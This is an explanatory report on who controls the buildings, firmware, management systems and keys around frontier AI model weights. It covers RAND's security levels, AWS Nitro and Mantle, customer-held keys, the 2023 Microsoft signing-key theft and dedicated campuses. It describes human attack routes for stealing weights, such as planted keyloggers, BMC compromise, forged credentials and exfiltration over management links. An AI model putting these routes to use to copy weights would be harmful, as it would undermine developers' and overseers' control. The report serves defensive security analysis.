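# Who Controls the Hardware Under Frontier AI Models: Compute Arrangements from Public Cloud to Self-Operated Campus

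## Which kinds of control over a data center give access to model weights?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and run frontier models, which are among the most capable AI systems of their day, in data centers. A company may rent the machines by the hour from a cloud provider, own the whole campus, or use one of several arrangements in between. The choice affects whose employees can physically reach the servers, who can change the software inside the chips, and who holds the administrator accounts.

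Control over a data center matters mostly because of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them needs only chips and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on weight theft from the American research organization RAND, is the source of most of the field's vocabulary on the subject. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. By RAND's count, at least one of the leading models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked beyond recovery by 2024.

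### Where the weights lie in the clear

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. During training, the software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to storage servers. Stored copies are routinely encrypted. Even the lowest of RAND's security levels includes encryption, and the next level specifies 256-bit keys. Someone who removes a drive from the rack can't read its data without the key.

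When a job needs the model, the checkpoint travels over the data center's network to a host server, an ordinary computer that feeds the accelerators (the chips that do the model's arithmetic, such as Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs). The checkpoint can be encrypted on this trip too, but software on the host usually decrypts the weights into main memory and copies them over PCIe, the server's internal wiring, into the accelerators' memory. A model of this size doesn't fit on one accelerator, so each holds a slice and exchanges results with the others over a fast private network. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, lists parties who could read the weights along this stretch: other customers' virtual machines on the same hardware, GPUs on the same network that take no part in the job, and anyone with a probe on the physical wiring.

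Model weights are readable inside the accelerator because the chip has to compute with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks for tamper protection around the compute cores and accelerator memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that isolate and encrypt data during processing, reduces this exposure. But according to *CloakLM*, an attacker can still recover the weights from accelerator memory with a hardware probe or a firmware-level bypass, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the present technology as never meant to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. Some leaks don't require a probe. RAND mentions LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw disclosed by researchers in January 2024, which let a malicious program on a shared machine read private GPU memory.

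*CloakLM* treats training as the safer phase because the weights then change constantly and sit on tightly controlled infrastructure. This reasoning depends on how good that control is, and the company in control may not be the laboratory. Weights are also sometimes stored on researchers' laptops, Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, an undated talk, though she expected laboratories to confine them to data centers.

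### Physical access, firmware and the management plane

Physical access is the ability to enter the room and touch the machines. RAND concluded that in most cases an intruder can use it to gain meaningful access to the data. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the intruder can plant a small device that records the password or key when a legitimate user next logs in. RAND found a USB cable with a remote-control chip inside it on sale for $180. A better-equipped intruder can freeze memory modules with liquid nitrogen, restart the machine with special software and read out what the modules still hold. Server technicians, guards, cleaners and cooling engineers all have physical access, and RAND describes how attackers posing as overnight janitors put keyloggers on computers at a London bank.

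Someone with only physical access has to work slowly, one cabinet at a time and on camera, and can't read a stolen drive without its encryption key.

Firmware is low-level software stored in chips and boards that runs beneath the operating system. An AI server has separate firmware for starting the machine, for the network card, for each accelerator and for the baseboard management controller, or BMC. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server's board that administrators use to switch the server on and off, reinstall it or reconfigure it remotely. According to CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, a BMC works separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down. CISA adds that operators often neglect the BMC's passwords, updates and network separation, and that an attacker who gets in may be able to run code before the server has started.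 Neal Ziring of the National Security Agency, quoted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA and CISA release BMC hardening guide*, called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and said it lets an attacker control a server while bypassing ordinary security tools.

Modern chips accept new firmware only with a valid digital signature. Control of firmware may therefore be split between companies. The manufacturer usually keeps the signing key, while whoever runs the machines decides which signed version to install and how soon to remove a flawed one. RAND regards theft of a firmware-signing key as likely only for very well-resourced attackers, but flaws in properly signed firmware are more common. In 2024, RAND called for defenders to audit the source code of all their hardware and named network cards and GPUs as an especially large gap. An attacker who compromises a component's firmware can read or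 alter what passes through that component, even after the operating system is reinstalled. To steal the weights, the attacker would still have to get two terabytes out of the building.

The management plane consists of the systems and accounts administrators use to provision, configure, monitor and repair machines. It includes the provisioning system that installs software on new servers, the scheduler that assigns jobs to them, the accounts that determine who may log in or open a storage volume, and the out-of-band network, which reaches the BMCs when the main network is down. Control of the management plane stands out for its scale. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* explains that BMC management tools let administrators handle large numbers of servers remotely, and that an intruder who takes over such a tool can reach the same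 servers. Someone with a sufficiently powerful account could start a job that copies the checkpoint without visiting the site.

Accidents with such accounts are fairly common. RAND lists hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, that left the consoles of Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, open to the internet with no password. It also lists ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that let outsiders take over customers' accounts remotely. The flaw was in a system that Microsoft ran for its customers, who had made no mistake.

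Each kind of control can lead to the others. A technician who replaces a board can put different firmware on it, and someone who plugs a cable into the right port in a cabinet can reach the out-of-band network. An administrator on the management plane can push firmware to thousands of BMCs in an afternoon, and a single compromised BMC shares a network with all the others. Network access can also give control of the doors, since locks and cameras are computers too. RAND describes activists who got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras, some of which offered a way onto the customer's internal network. In the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target, the attackers got in through the heating and ventilation contractor. A building's owner normally hires such contractors, and may have no involvement with the servers.

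Limits on outgoing traffic show how the three kinds of control depend on one another. RAND suggests letting researchers work with weights on a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the two-terabyte file would take about 570 years to copy out. RAND advises a large margin because a thief might keep only four bits of each weight, and a fraction of the model could still be dangerous. Even if the thief had to copy only a hundredth of the data, it would take more than five years. But an administrator who can edit the limit can remove it in a minute, so RAND's stricter levels enforce it in hardware, for example with a low-bandwidth cable, which a person in the room can still swap.

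### Encryption keys

A laboratory can keep control of the keys that decrypt its model weights, wherever the machines are. It can hold the keys in its own key management system and release them only to machines it has approved. A storage provider, a drive-disposal contractor or someone who steals a drive then gets only encrypted data.

The difficulty comes when the model runs, because the key or the decrypted weights must then be on a machine whose firmware and surroundings may belong to someone else. Keys are also far easier to steal than weights, since a 256-bit key is 32 bytes. Many of the specialists RAND consulted thought it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, such as a chip's power draw or radio emissions, because the file is too big for so narrow a channel. RAND also worries about "break glass" accounts, which may give a few people in operations or legal departments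 emergency access to every key and which bypass many of the other defenses. Even if the customer holds the keys, it therefore matters which machines receive them and who can override a refusal to release them.

### Landlord, operator, tenant and chip vendor

Every arrangement has four roles. The landlord owns or leases out the land and the building. The operator's staff run the machines day to day. The tenant, here the AI laboratory, uses the machines for its work. The chip vendor designs the accelerator and normally signs its firmware. One firm can fill all four roles, as Google can when it trains its own models on its own TPUs in a data center it owns and runs. At the other extreme, each role belongs to a different firm, as when a laboratory rents Nvidia machines from a specialist AI cloud that rents its hall from a property company.

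Separating the roles can be useful even inside one firm. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on Kubernetes, has a threat model that assumes the party that racks and cables the machine won't physically attack the silicon, but treats the party that runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, as untrusted. In a public cloud, both are usually the same company, such as Amazon or Microsoft. The separation makes sense against a rogue administrator or a hacker with an administrator's password, neither of whom can get into the hall. It is much weaker against the company itself, or a government that can give the company orders.

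Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything, people included, that must behave correctly for a secret to stay secret. Suppose a laboratory rents whole servers from a specialist cloud in a leased hall. For the weights to stay secret, the laboratory has to rely on:

- its own staff;
- the cloud company, which runs the management plane;
- the landlord, whose guards and engineers can enter the hall;
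- the maker of the server and its BMC;
- the makers of the processor, the accelerator and the network card.

These parts involve seven organizations if each has a different maker, not counting subcontractors. The *C8s* threat model does not require trust in the hypervisor, the host's operating system and startup firmware, the Kubernetes controls or any privileged operators. It still requires trust in the chip makers, and in the cloud company and the landlord because they can physically access the hardware. The design therefore greatly reduces the amount of trusted software but reduces the number of trusted companies much less.

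### RAND's five security levels

How much a laboratory should worry about this depends on who is trying to get in. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, then defined a security level to defend against each, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the attacker definitions and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new scale for research secrets. The older names are still widely used.

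| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what RAND asks of the place that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | An ordinary cloud data center with guards |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Guards, visitor logs, weights on servers only; a standard cloud qualifies |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Machines that no other organization shares; security staff who do not work for the building's owner |
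| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | At least a separate room; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's full infrastructure | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

The hosting arrangement starts to matter at SL3, where RAND no longer accepts relying on the data center owner's guards or sharing a server with other customers. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide the isolation SL4 requires, though "a more boutique service" might. These are expert judgments from 2024, and RAND offers the levels as a rough calibration tool, without an audit or certificate. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought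 nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND considered SL5 out of reach at the time.

### Seven arrangements from rented server to state-owned site

The forms of hosting fall roughly along a line, beginning with the one in which the laboratory owns least.

1. On a public cloud, the laboratory rents capacity in data centers that the provider runs for many customers.
2. In a dedicated region or campus, a cloud company still runs everything but sets the site aside for one customer.
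3. A reserved cluster at a specialist AI cloud, or neocloud, gives the laboratory a fixed block of accelerators for months or years, sometimes as bare metal, meaning whole servers without the provider's hypervisor.
4. In wholesale colocation, the laboratory installs its own machines in powered and cooled halls that it leases.
5. A build-to-suit landlord constructs a building to one tenant's specification and leases it to that tenant for a long term.
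6. On a self-operated campus, the laboratory owns the site and its own staff run the machines.
7. At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the state owns land and equipment and a private contractor runs them.

The last entry fits the line badly, because the laboratory may own nothing there and yet work inside a fenced government site. It is included because it shows most plainly that one party can own the hardware while another operates it. The state owns every server, and the contractor's employees have the badges and passwords. Private arrangements can also divide ownership from operation. A laboratory that owns its campus may hire another firm to replace failed parts, which gives that firm physical access. A laboratory that owns no hardware may rent bare-metal servers, choose the operating system and hold the storage keys, while the cloud company keeps control of the BMC.

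## Who can reach the weights on a public cloud?

On a public cloud, the provider owns or leases the building, buys or designs the servers, decides which firmware they run and employs the people who manage them. The laboratory controls its own accounts, the operating system on the rented servers, the software that runs on it and, if it chooses, the encryption keys.

While the model runs, its weights are decrypted in the memory of the provider's servers, so any of the provider's staff who can read that memory can read the weights. On a conventional cloud server, they usually can. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. An administrator with that access can inspect any virtual machine on the server. AWS has also published the most detailed account of how a provider can remove that access from its own staff.

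### Amazon's Nitro System

AWS rents out servers, which it calls instances, through a service called EC2. Every instance type launched since the beginning of 2018 runs on a platform called Nitro, according to AWS's security whitepaper on Nitro (2024).

AWS designed Nitro to move the provider's work off the main board, where customers' programs run, and onto separate cards. Each card is a small computer with its own processor and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards handle storage, networking and every command that arrives from AWS's management systems. One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server and is the server's only link to the control plane, AWS's name for the services that start, stop and reconfigure machines.

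When the server powers on, the Controller starts first, running code fixed in its silicon. It measures each later stage of its own firmware, and if a measurement has changed, the keys for the next stage stay locked and AWS takes the server out of service. The Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC (the small remote-management computer on the board) in reset until the Controller has verified their firmware. The chip also stops the main processors from rewriting firmware, which matters most on bare-metal servers, where a customer could otherwise leave altered firmware behind for the next tenant. AWS controls the BMC even on these servers. In AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Controller manages a bare-metal server through a private link to the BMC.

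If the customer has rented a virtual machine, the Controller then loads a hypervisor that has no network connection, general file system or command line, so an administrator has nothing to log in to. The keys that encrypt storage and network traffic exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, which AWS says neither its staff nor the customer's programs can reach.

AWS employees who need to repair a server, including the most privileged staff, can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which returns customer data. AWS admits that, because of this design, engineers sometimes can't diagnose a subtle fault on the spot and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware. In April 2024, AWS extended its claim about customer data to cover data that customers send to accelerators, naming its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU instance (AWSInsider,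 2024).

This makes the people who write and sign the Nitro firmware much more important, since a malicious update could restore the missing login. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the company's safeguards. At least one other team member or stakeholder and one long-serving EC2 engineer review every change, which then goes through automated tests that no one can skip. The signing key is accessible only through the automated release pipeline, which logs each use. AWS then releases the new version to data centers in waves. An employee who wanted to add a back door would have to get it past the reviewers or take over the pipeline.

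### What NCC Group checked

Most of this account comes from AWS. In late 2022 the company hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the firm's report, assessed seven claims:

1. No employee of the provider has a way to log in to the host server.
2. No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
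3. No employee can reach customer content on the server's own drives or on encrypted volumes in EBS, AWS's network storage.
4. No employee can reach encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS logs every such command.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software that an authorized service delivers, and no employee can put code on them directly.

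The reviewers concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. They found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, such as the "break glass" accounts that worried RAND. Quotas limit how many machines one authorized person can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. On the seventh claim, they judged that even a malicious Nitro developer could not add unauthorized functions to the system. Customers can still choose unencrypted EBS volumes, which the third claim does not cover.

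The reviewers based these judgments mostly on interviews with Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and on documents from AWS. They read the internal documents on an AWS system and took no copies. They ran no tests and did not examine how AWS had built particular components. They wrote that they could not vouch that the finished system matches the design.

The scope was also narrow. It excluded the EC2 control plane in general, the Nitro cards, their firmware and software, the hypervisor and the physical security of the buildings. Redford and Kuan either excluded the question of how well the boot process and the cards would withstand an attacker with physical access, or left it to other work. A technician who replaces parts in the hall can touch the machine without a login. A laboratory worried about a state intelligence service would want answers on all these exclusions. For the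 buildings, it has AWS's own description, in *Nitro System security in context*, of guards, biometric checks and escorted visitors.

Outside scrutiny since 2023 has been patchy. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a talk by an AWS vice president, listed the 2023 NCC Group report as the only independent review of Nitro itself. Wilson also cited the AWS Service Terms, which now include the restrictions on operator access, and called them legally binding. A customer could therefore sue over a breach, but a court couldn't get back a stolen copy of a model. NCC Group has also reviewed AWS's managed version of the Kubernetes scheduler, where AWS claims that its staff can install software only through a trusted pipeline and that customers can see staff actions in their own audit logs.

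AWS's newest evidence is a mathematical proof. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small part of the hypervisor that alone controls access to customers' memory. AWS has proved that this code keeps one virtual machine's data from other virtual machines and from the rest of the hypervisor. The proof is 330,000 lines long, by Wilson's count, and a computer checks it. So far it covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The component is available on servers with Graviton5, AWS's latest general-purpose processor. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, so it doesn't cover attacks that tamper with the hardware. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

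Some audits do cover buildings. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, has a report under C5, a German government-backed scheme whose criteria include physical security. AWS describes it as a Type 1 report, meaning that the auditors assessed the design and implementation of the controls. For a Type 2 report, they would also have tested how well the controls worked over a period of months.

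### Mantle, and weights in the provider's own account

A laboratory may also let a cloud provider sell access to its model. AWS does this through Amazon Bedrock, whose newer interface offers the latest GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*. On Bedrock the model runs in an account that AWS owns and the laboratory cannot enter. This protects businesses that use the model, because the laboratory can't read their prompts, but it also leaves the laboratory without administrative control over the machines that hold its weights. AWS runs the hardware, the operating system and the inference software.

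Mantle is the software that performs this work, and all Bedrock models run on it, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. In AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025), Mantle's lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, explains that AWS leaves out the usual remote-login tools and serial consoles, so its staff cannot sign in to the machines. Every software update needs a valid signature before deployment. The services that handle model weights also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software a machine has started, based on measurements from a security module that Nitro provides.

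Liguori explicitly promises that no operator can read customer data, meaning prompts and answers. The absence of logins should also protect the weights, but he makes no separate promise about them. He also doesn't explain whether a laboratory can check the attestations itself or has any say over updates. AWS has published no outside review of Mantle comparable to the 2023 report on Nitro.

A laboratory that rents its own servers can do some of this checking. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to build and attest a server image that even the customer's administrators can't log in to. The laboratory can then release its decryption key only to servers whose measurements match the approved image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper on confidential inference lists restricted operator access, hardware isolation and attestation among the guarantees that the service provider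 supplies. The security of the scheme therefore still depends partly on the provider's conduct.

### When the provider also designs the accelerator

Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015, designs Amazon's Nitro hardware, Graviton processors and Trainium accelerators. Google designs its own TPUs, and Microsoft has an accelerator called Maia.

A laboratory that rents Nvidia GPUs from AWS has to trust Nvidia and the maker of the main processor as well as AWS. If it rents Trainium chips attached to a Graviton processor, AWS replaces both vendors, though outside foundries still manufacture the silicon. Removing a vendor also removes a group of engineers, a signing key and an update channel that an attacker might have used. A provider can also audit firmware it wrote, which would narrow the auditing gap that RAND identified.

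Nvidia's recent data center GPUs can attest to their identity and firmware with a key that Nvidia certifies and the cloud provider does not hold. If the provider makes the accelerator, the laboratory loses this independent check, because the certificate comes from the company it is trying to verify. A stolen signing key, a bribed engineer or a court order at that one company could then affect every layer of the machine.

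Whether a laboratory is safer with the cloud provider's own chips or another firm's depends on the attacker. The provider's own chips involve fewer vendors, which helps against a foreign intelligence service that gets in through suppliers. An accelerator from another firm is better protection against the provider itself, or a government that can give the provider orders. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out Nvidia machines alongside their own chips, so a laboratory can often choose.

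### Staff approval and customer-held keys

Microsoft and Google have focused more of their published work on asking customers before staff access their data. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, a feature called Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject access when a Microsoft engineer needs their data to resolve a support request. Google's Access Approval works similarly, and its Access Transparency service gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content. Google has also described an internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, that checks whether the code running on its production machines has been reviewed.

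An approval step implies that the engineer has some technical means of access once the customer agrees. Neither company requires approval in emergencies or for legal demands, and Microsoft also makes an exception for engineers who accidentally see customer data while repairing the platform. As written, Amazon's claim that no means of access exists is therefore stronger. Approval still has some value, because the customer learns that someone at the provider wants access.

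Customers can also control their own encryption keys. An AWS (2026) presentation lists options including "bring your own key" (BYOK) and an external key store (XKS). With BYOK, the customer generates a key and gives a copy to the provider's key service. With XKS, the key stays on a device the customer controls outside AWS, and AWS has to send a request there each time it needs the key. Google also offers an external option and can attach a reason to each request, so a customer can refuse one prompted by, say, a third party's demand for data. Microsoft's Managed HSM keeps keys in tamper-resistant hardware in Microsoft's own data centers, and Microsoft states that its staff can't extract them.

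If a laboratory shuts off its external encryption key, no new machine can open the stored model checkpoint, but machines that have already loaded the model still hold the weights. Amazon told customers when it launched its European cloud that encrypted content is useless without the decryption keys, which is true of a checkpoint in storage but not of a running model.

### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

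In 2023 hackers accessed customers' data on Microsoft's cloud without entering a building or touching any firmware. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US Department of Homeland Security had set up to investigate major incidents.

When someone signs in to Microsoft's online mail, Microsoft issues a token, a short signed file that proves who the person is. Storm-0558, a group associated with China, had obtained a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so it could write its own tokens. These should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens meant that its business mail service accepted them too. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into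 US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the US Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account".

Storm-0558 read mail at 22 organizations. The breach affected more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The State Department, one of the customers, detected the suspicious activity on June 15, 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. BTW Media notes that the department had access to enhanced mailbox logs. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. At the time of the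 Board's report, Microsoft did not know how the group had stolen the key. The Board found that the intrusion was preventable and, as TechTarget reported, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

A mail service has to process its customers' messages, unlike a provider of rented servers, so the comparison with model weights is limited. But the identity systems are similar. An attacker who forged the credentials of a laboratory's cloud administrator could have the control plane attach the volume holding the checkpoint to a new server and the key service decrypt it. Nitro's protections would still work as designed, since no AWS employee would have logged in to anything. The EC2 control plane, which would carry out these commands, is one of the parts that NCC Group left out.

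Attestation can narrow this gap if the laboratory releases keys only to approved server images and the attacker cannot change that rule. If the rule is a setting in the same cloud account, an attacker with forged administrator credentials can change it. A rule enforced by an external key device with its own logins would still hold if the provider's identity system failed.

Microsoft reports that it has since moved its token-signing keys into hardware security modules that replace them automatically, and it has made more detailed logs available at no extra charge. The Board also made recommendations to all cloud providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, so the panel that investigated the theft could no longer check the fixes.

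### Legal orders served on the provider

A government can also ask the provider for the data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored abroad. Some orders require secrecy. The US government could serve an order on an American laboratory directly, so the main effect of going to the provider instead may be that the laboratory doesn't find out. Other governments have power over the data centers on their own territory, whoever owns them.

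If Amazon's claims about Nitro are correct, its staff have no command that would copy a customer's memory if they were ordered to do so. AWS could still write one, because it controls the firmware and the pipeline that signs it. US law is unsettled on whether a court can make a company do that. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing an iPhone's passcode. Apple fought the order, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before any higher court ruled.

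Providers' legal exposure has received more study in Europe. The law firm Greenberg Traurig examined the AWS European Sovereign Cloud for SLM Rijk, the body that manages the Dutch government's dealings with large cloud suppliers. The firm thought the United States was unlikely to gain access to customer data there (CIO Platform, *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk*, 2026). The study covered only legal questions, not AWS's technical or organizational measures. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened so far.

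### Who holds what, and on what evidence

The table uses AWS as the example, because it has published the most.

| | Who holds it | How good the public evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The provider, and its landlord where it leases | Mostly the provider's own description. The C5 audit covers physical security in the European Sovereign Cloud only. Redford and Kuan excluded it. |
| Firmware | The provider signs its own and decides what to install. Outside vendors such as Nvidia sign theirs. | AWS describes the process, and NCC Group reviewed its design. Neither the firmware nor the cards were in NCC Group's scope. |
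| Management plane | The provider, with the customer's accounts acting through it | The strongest for commands that reach a Nitro server, which have a design review and contract terms behind them. The wider control plane rests on the provider's statements. |
| Keys | The laboratory, if it uses an external store. Working keys still enter the provider's hardware. | AWS's own description of the Nitro cards |

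## What changes when a cloud company dedicates a region or campus to one customer?

A cloud company can dedicate a whole site to one customer by building and running a campus for a single laboratory, installing its cloud in a building the customer provides, or running a region with no internet connection for classified government work. The customer doesn't share the machines with other customers. How much control it gets depends on who staffs the site, who installs the firmware and where the management plane runs.

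### Amazon's and Microsoft's campuses

Project Rainier is the computing cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic. Amazon owns the chips at the cluster's main campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses them, according to *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, an entry in a directory that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI counts 18 operating buildings with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing, and expects 1,925 megawatts in early 2028. As of November 2026, New Carlisle ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The ranking is uncertain because about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4, and the runner-up, xAI's Colossus 2, is 9% smaller.

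The rest of Rainier is harder to locate. Amazon describes the project as spread over several American data centers. Epoch AI thinks two Mississippi sites, covered in its *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland*, are likely part of it, but marks Anthropic's use of them as speculative. Outsiders would have little basis for estimating the scale without Anthropic's April 2026 report that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

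Amazon calls Rainier an EC2 cluster, so Anthropic presumably rents the machines through the same service as ordinary customers. If so, Amazon's staff or contractors guard the data halls and repair the servers, AWS signs and installs the Nitro firmware that limits what those staff can read, and AWS's control plane starts and stops the machines. In an article on its AI infrastructure, Amazon states as a principle that the operator must not be able to access customers' model weights. This is more explicit than Liguori's promise about Mantle, but it is still the provider's own statement. The companies have not published their contract, so it isn't public whether Anthropic has any say over who enters the halls.

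Microsoft's equivalent for OpenAI is a family of sites called Fairwater. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists the Mount Pleasant campus at 369 megawatts now and 2,263 in 2028, which would make it the largest site in the directory. Microsoft (2026) counted nearly 550 full-time employees on site when construction of the first facility ended in June, and said that both it and its contractors were hiring. Lehr (2026), in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*, reported that the number could reach 800 once a second facility is running. Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, reported that in October village planners backed a revised plan for more than 5.8 million square feet. Many of the employees may never work on the servers, but the headcount gives some idea of how many people a laboratory relies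 on when another company runs a large campus for it.

OpenAI shares Microsoft's Fairwater sites with other users. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products among the users of the network that joins the sites. The Superintelligence Team builds its own models, so OpenAI shares the network with its operator, which is also a competitor. The article does not explain how Microsoft keeps the two apart.

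Microsoft leases the Atlanta site from QTS, the data center company that built it, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Two more buildings are going up on the same campus, and Epoch AI does not know who will occupy them. A single training job can span Wisconsin and Georgia, so model updates may travel between the two states over Microsoft's fiber. Microsoft's article covers the speed of these links but not whether they are encrypted. Amazon says it encrypts all data traveling between its locations.

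Neither Microsoft nor AWS presents these campuses as able to run alone. Microsoft designed the Fairwater sites to work together over the network, and AWS's control plane manages each EC2 cluster.

### The provider's cloud in the customer's building

Oracle, Amazon and Google sell versions of their clouds that they install in a customer's data center, mainly to governments and companies that can't move their data elsewhere. A laboratory could buy one. It could also let a cloud company offer its model on one, which would put the weights in a building guarded by a government or a bank.

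Oracle's smallest system has three racks and Google's has four, far less than New Carlisle. These systems are too small to train a frontier model, but a single rack of 72 current Nvidia GPUs has enough memory to hold a two-terabyte model.

Oracle Dedicated Region is a complete Oracle cloud region in the customer's building. According to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security*, the customer guards the building and must attest to its visitor logs, cameras, two-factor entry and intrusion alarms. Oracle maintains the hardware and updates the firmware and software on its racks, which stand in a caged area inside. Oracle schedules repair visits and the customer must let its staff in, according to Oracle's *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ*. Oracle's technicians therefore can't turn up unannounced, which is an advantage over a public cloud.

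The customer's control ends at the cage. An older Oracle e-book describes cameras, locks and alarms on the cage, all installed and monitored by Oracle. The current documentation says only that Oracle works with the customer to restrict access. For a smaller, rack-sized product, Oracle's *Security Responsibilities* explains that Oracle puts numbered tamper labels on every panel and expects the customer to ensure that only authorized Oracle personnel can access the equipment.

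Dedicated Region has its own management console and no connection to Oracle's public regions, but Oracle's staff still run it from outside over an internet connection that Oracle requires. A customer may put its own firewall on the connection and block other traffic, but it must always let Oracle's management traffic through unrestricted and apply any change to the list of required traffic within 72 hours. Another line gives Oracle emergency access to the routers at the region's edge.

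Each of the two internet circuits carries 10 gigabits per second, enough to move a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. RAND's stricter security levels include hardware limits on outgoing data, but a customer could not put one on Oracle's management traffic without breaking Oracle's conditions. The firewall can still stop a thief from sending the model to an arbitrary address. The remaining route is through Oracle's systems, where Oracle relies on logging and on short, approved sessions through a gateway server that checks for a hardware security key.

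Oracle's Operator Access Control service lets customers approve, record and cut off sessions by Oracle staff. It supports three products that Oracle installs on customers' premises, but Dedicated Region, which is also installed there, is not on the list. According to Oracle, the service covers people typing commands but not Oracle's automated tools.

Amazon launched its version, AWS AI Factories, in December 2025. The customer supplies the power and a hall in a building it owns or leases, and AWS installs Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs. At the launch, AWS (2025) promised "complete separation and operating independence". The product's FAQ describes more limited independence, since only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure. Customers manage their machines through the console of a parent Region, an ordinary AWS region elsewhere, where the factory appears as one more data center zone.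 Training and inference stay inside the building unless the customer chooses to use services in the Region, so data can remain on site even though commands come from outside.

AWS will also apply nationality or clearance rules to local personnel at an AI Factory, but this offer doesn't cover the engineers elsewhere who write and sign its Nitro firmware.

Verdict's *AWS introduces AI Factories for on-premises AI infrastructure* reports that AWS and Nvidia are preparing an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia with up to 150,000 chips, in a data center run by HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In this unusual arrangement, HUMAIN would control the building and Amazon would control the machines. AWS says it works with the makers of closed-weight models to decide what its AI Factories can offer, so a laboratory should be able to keep its model out of a particular country.

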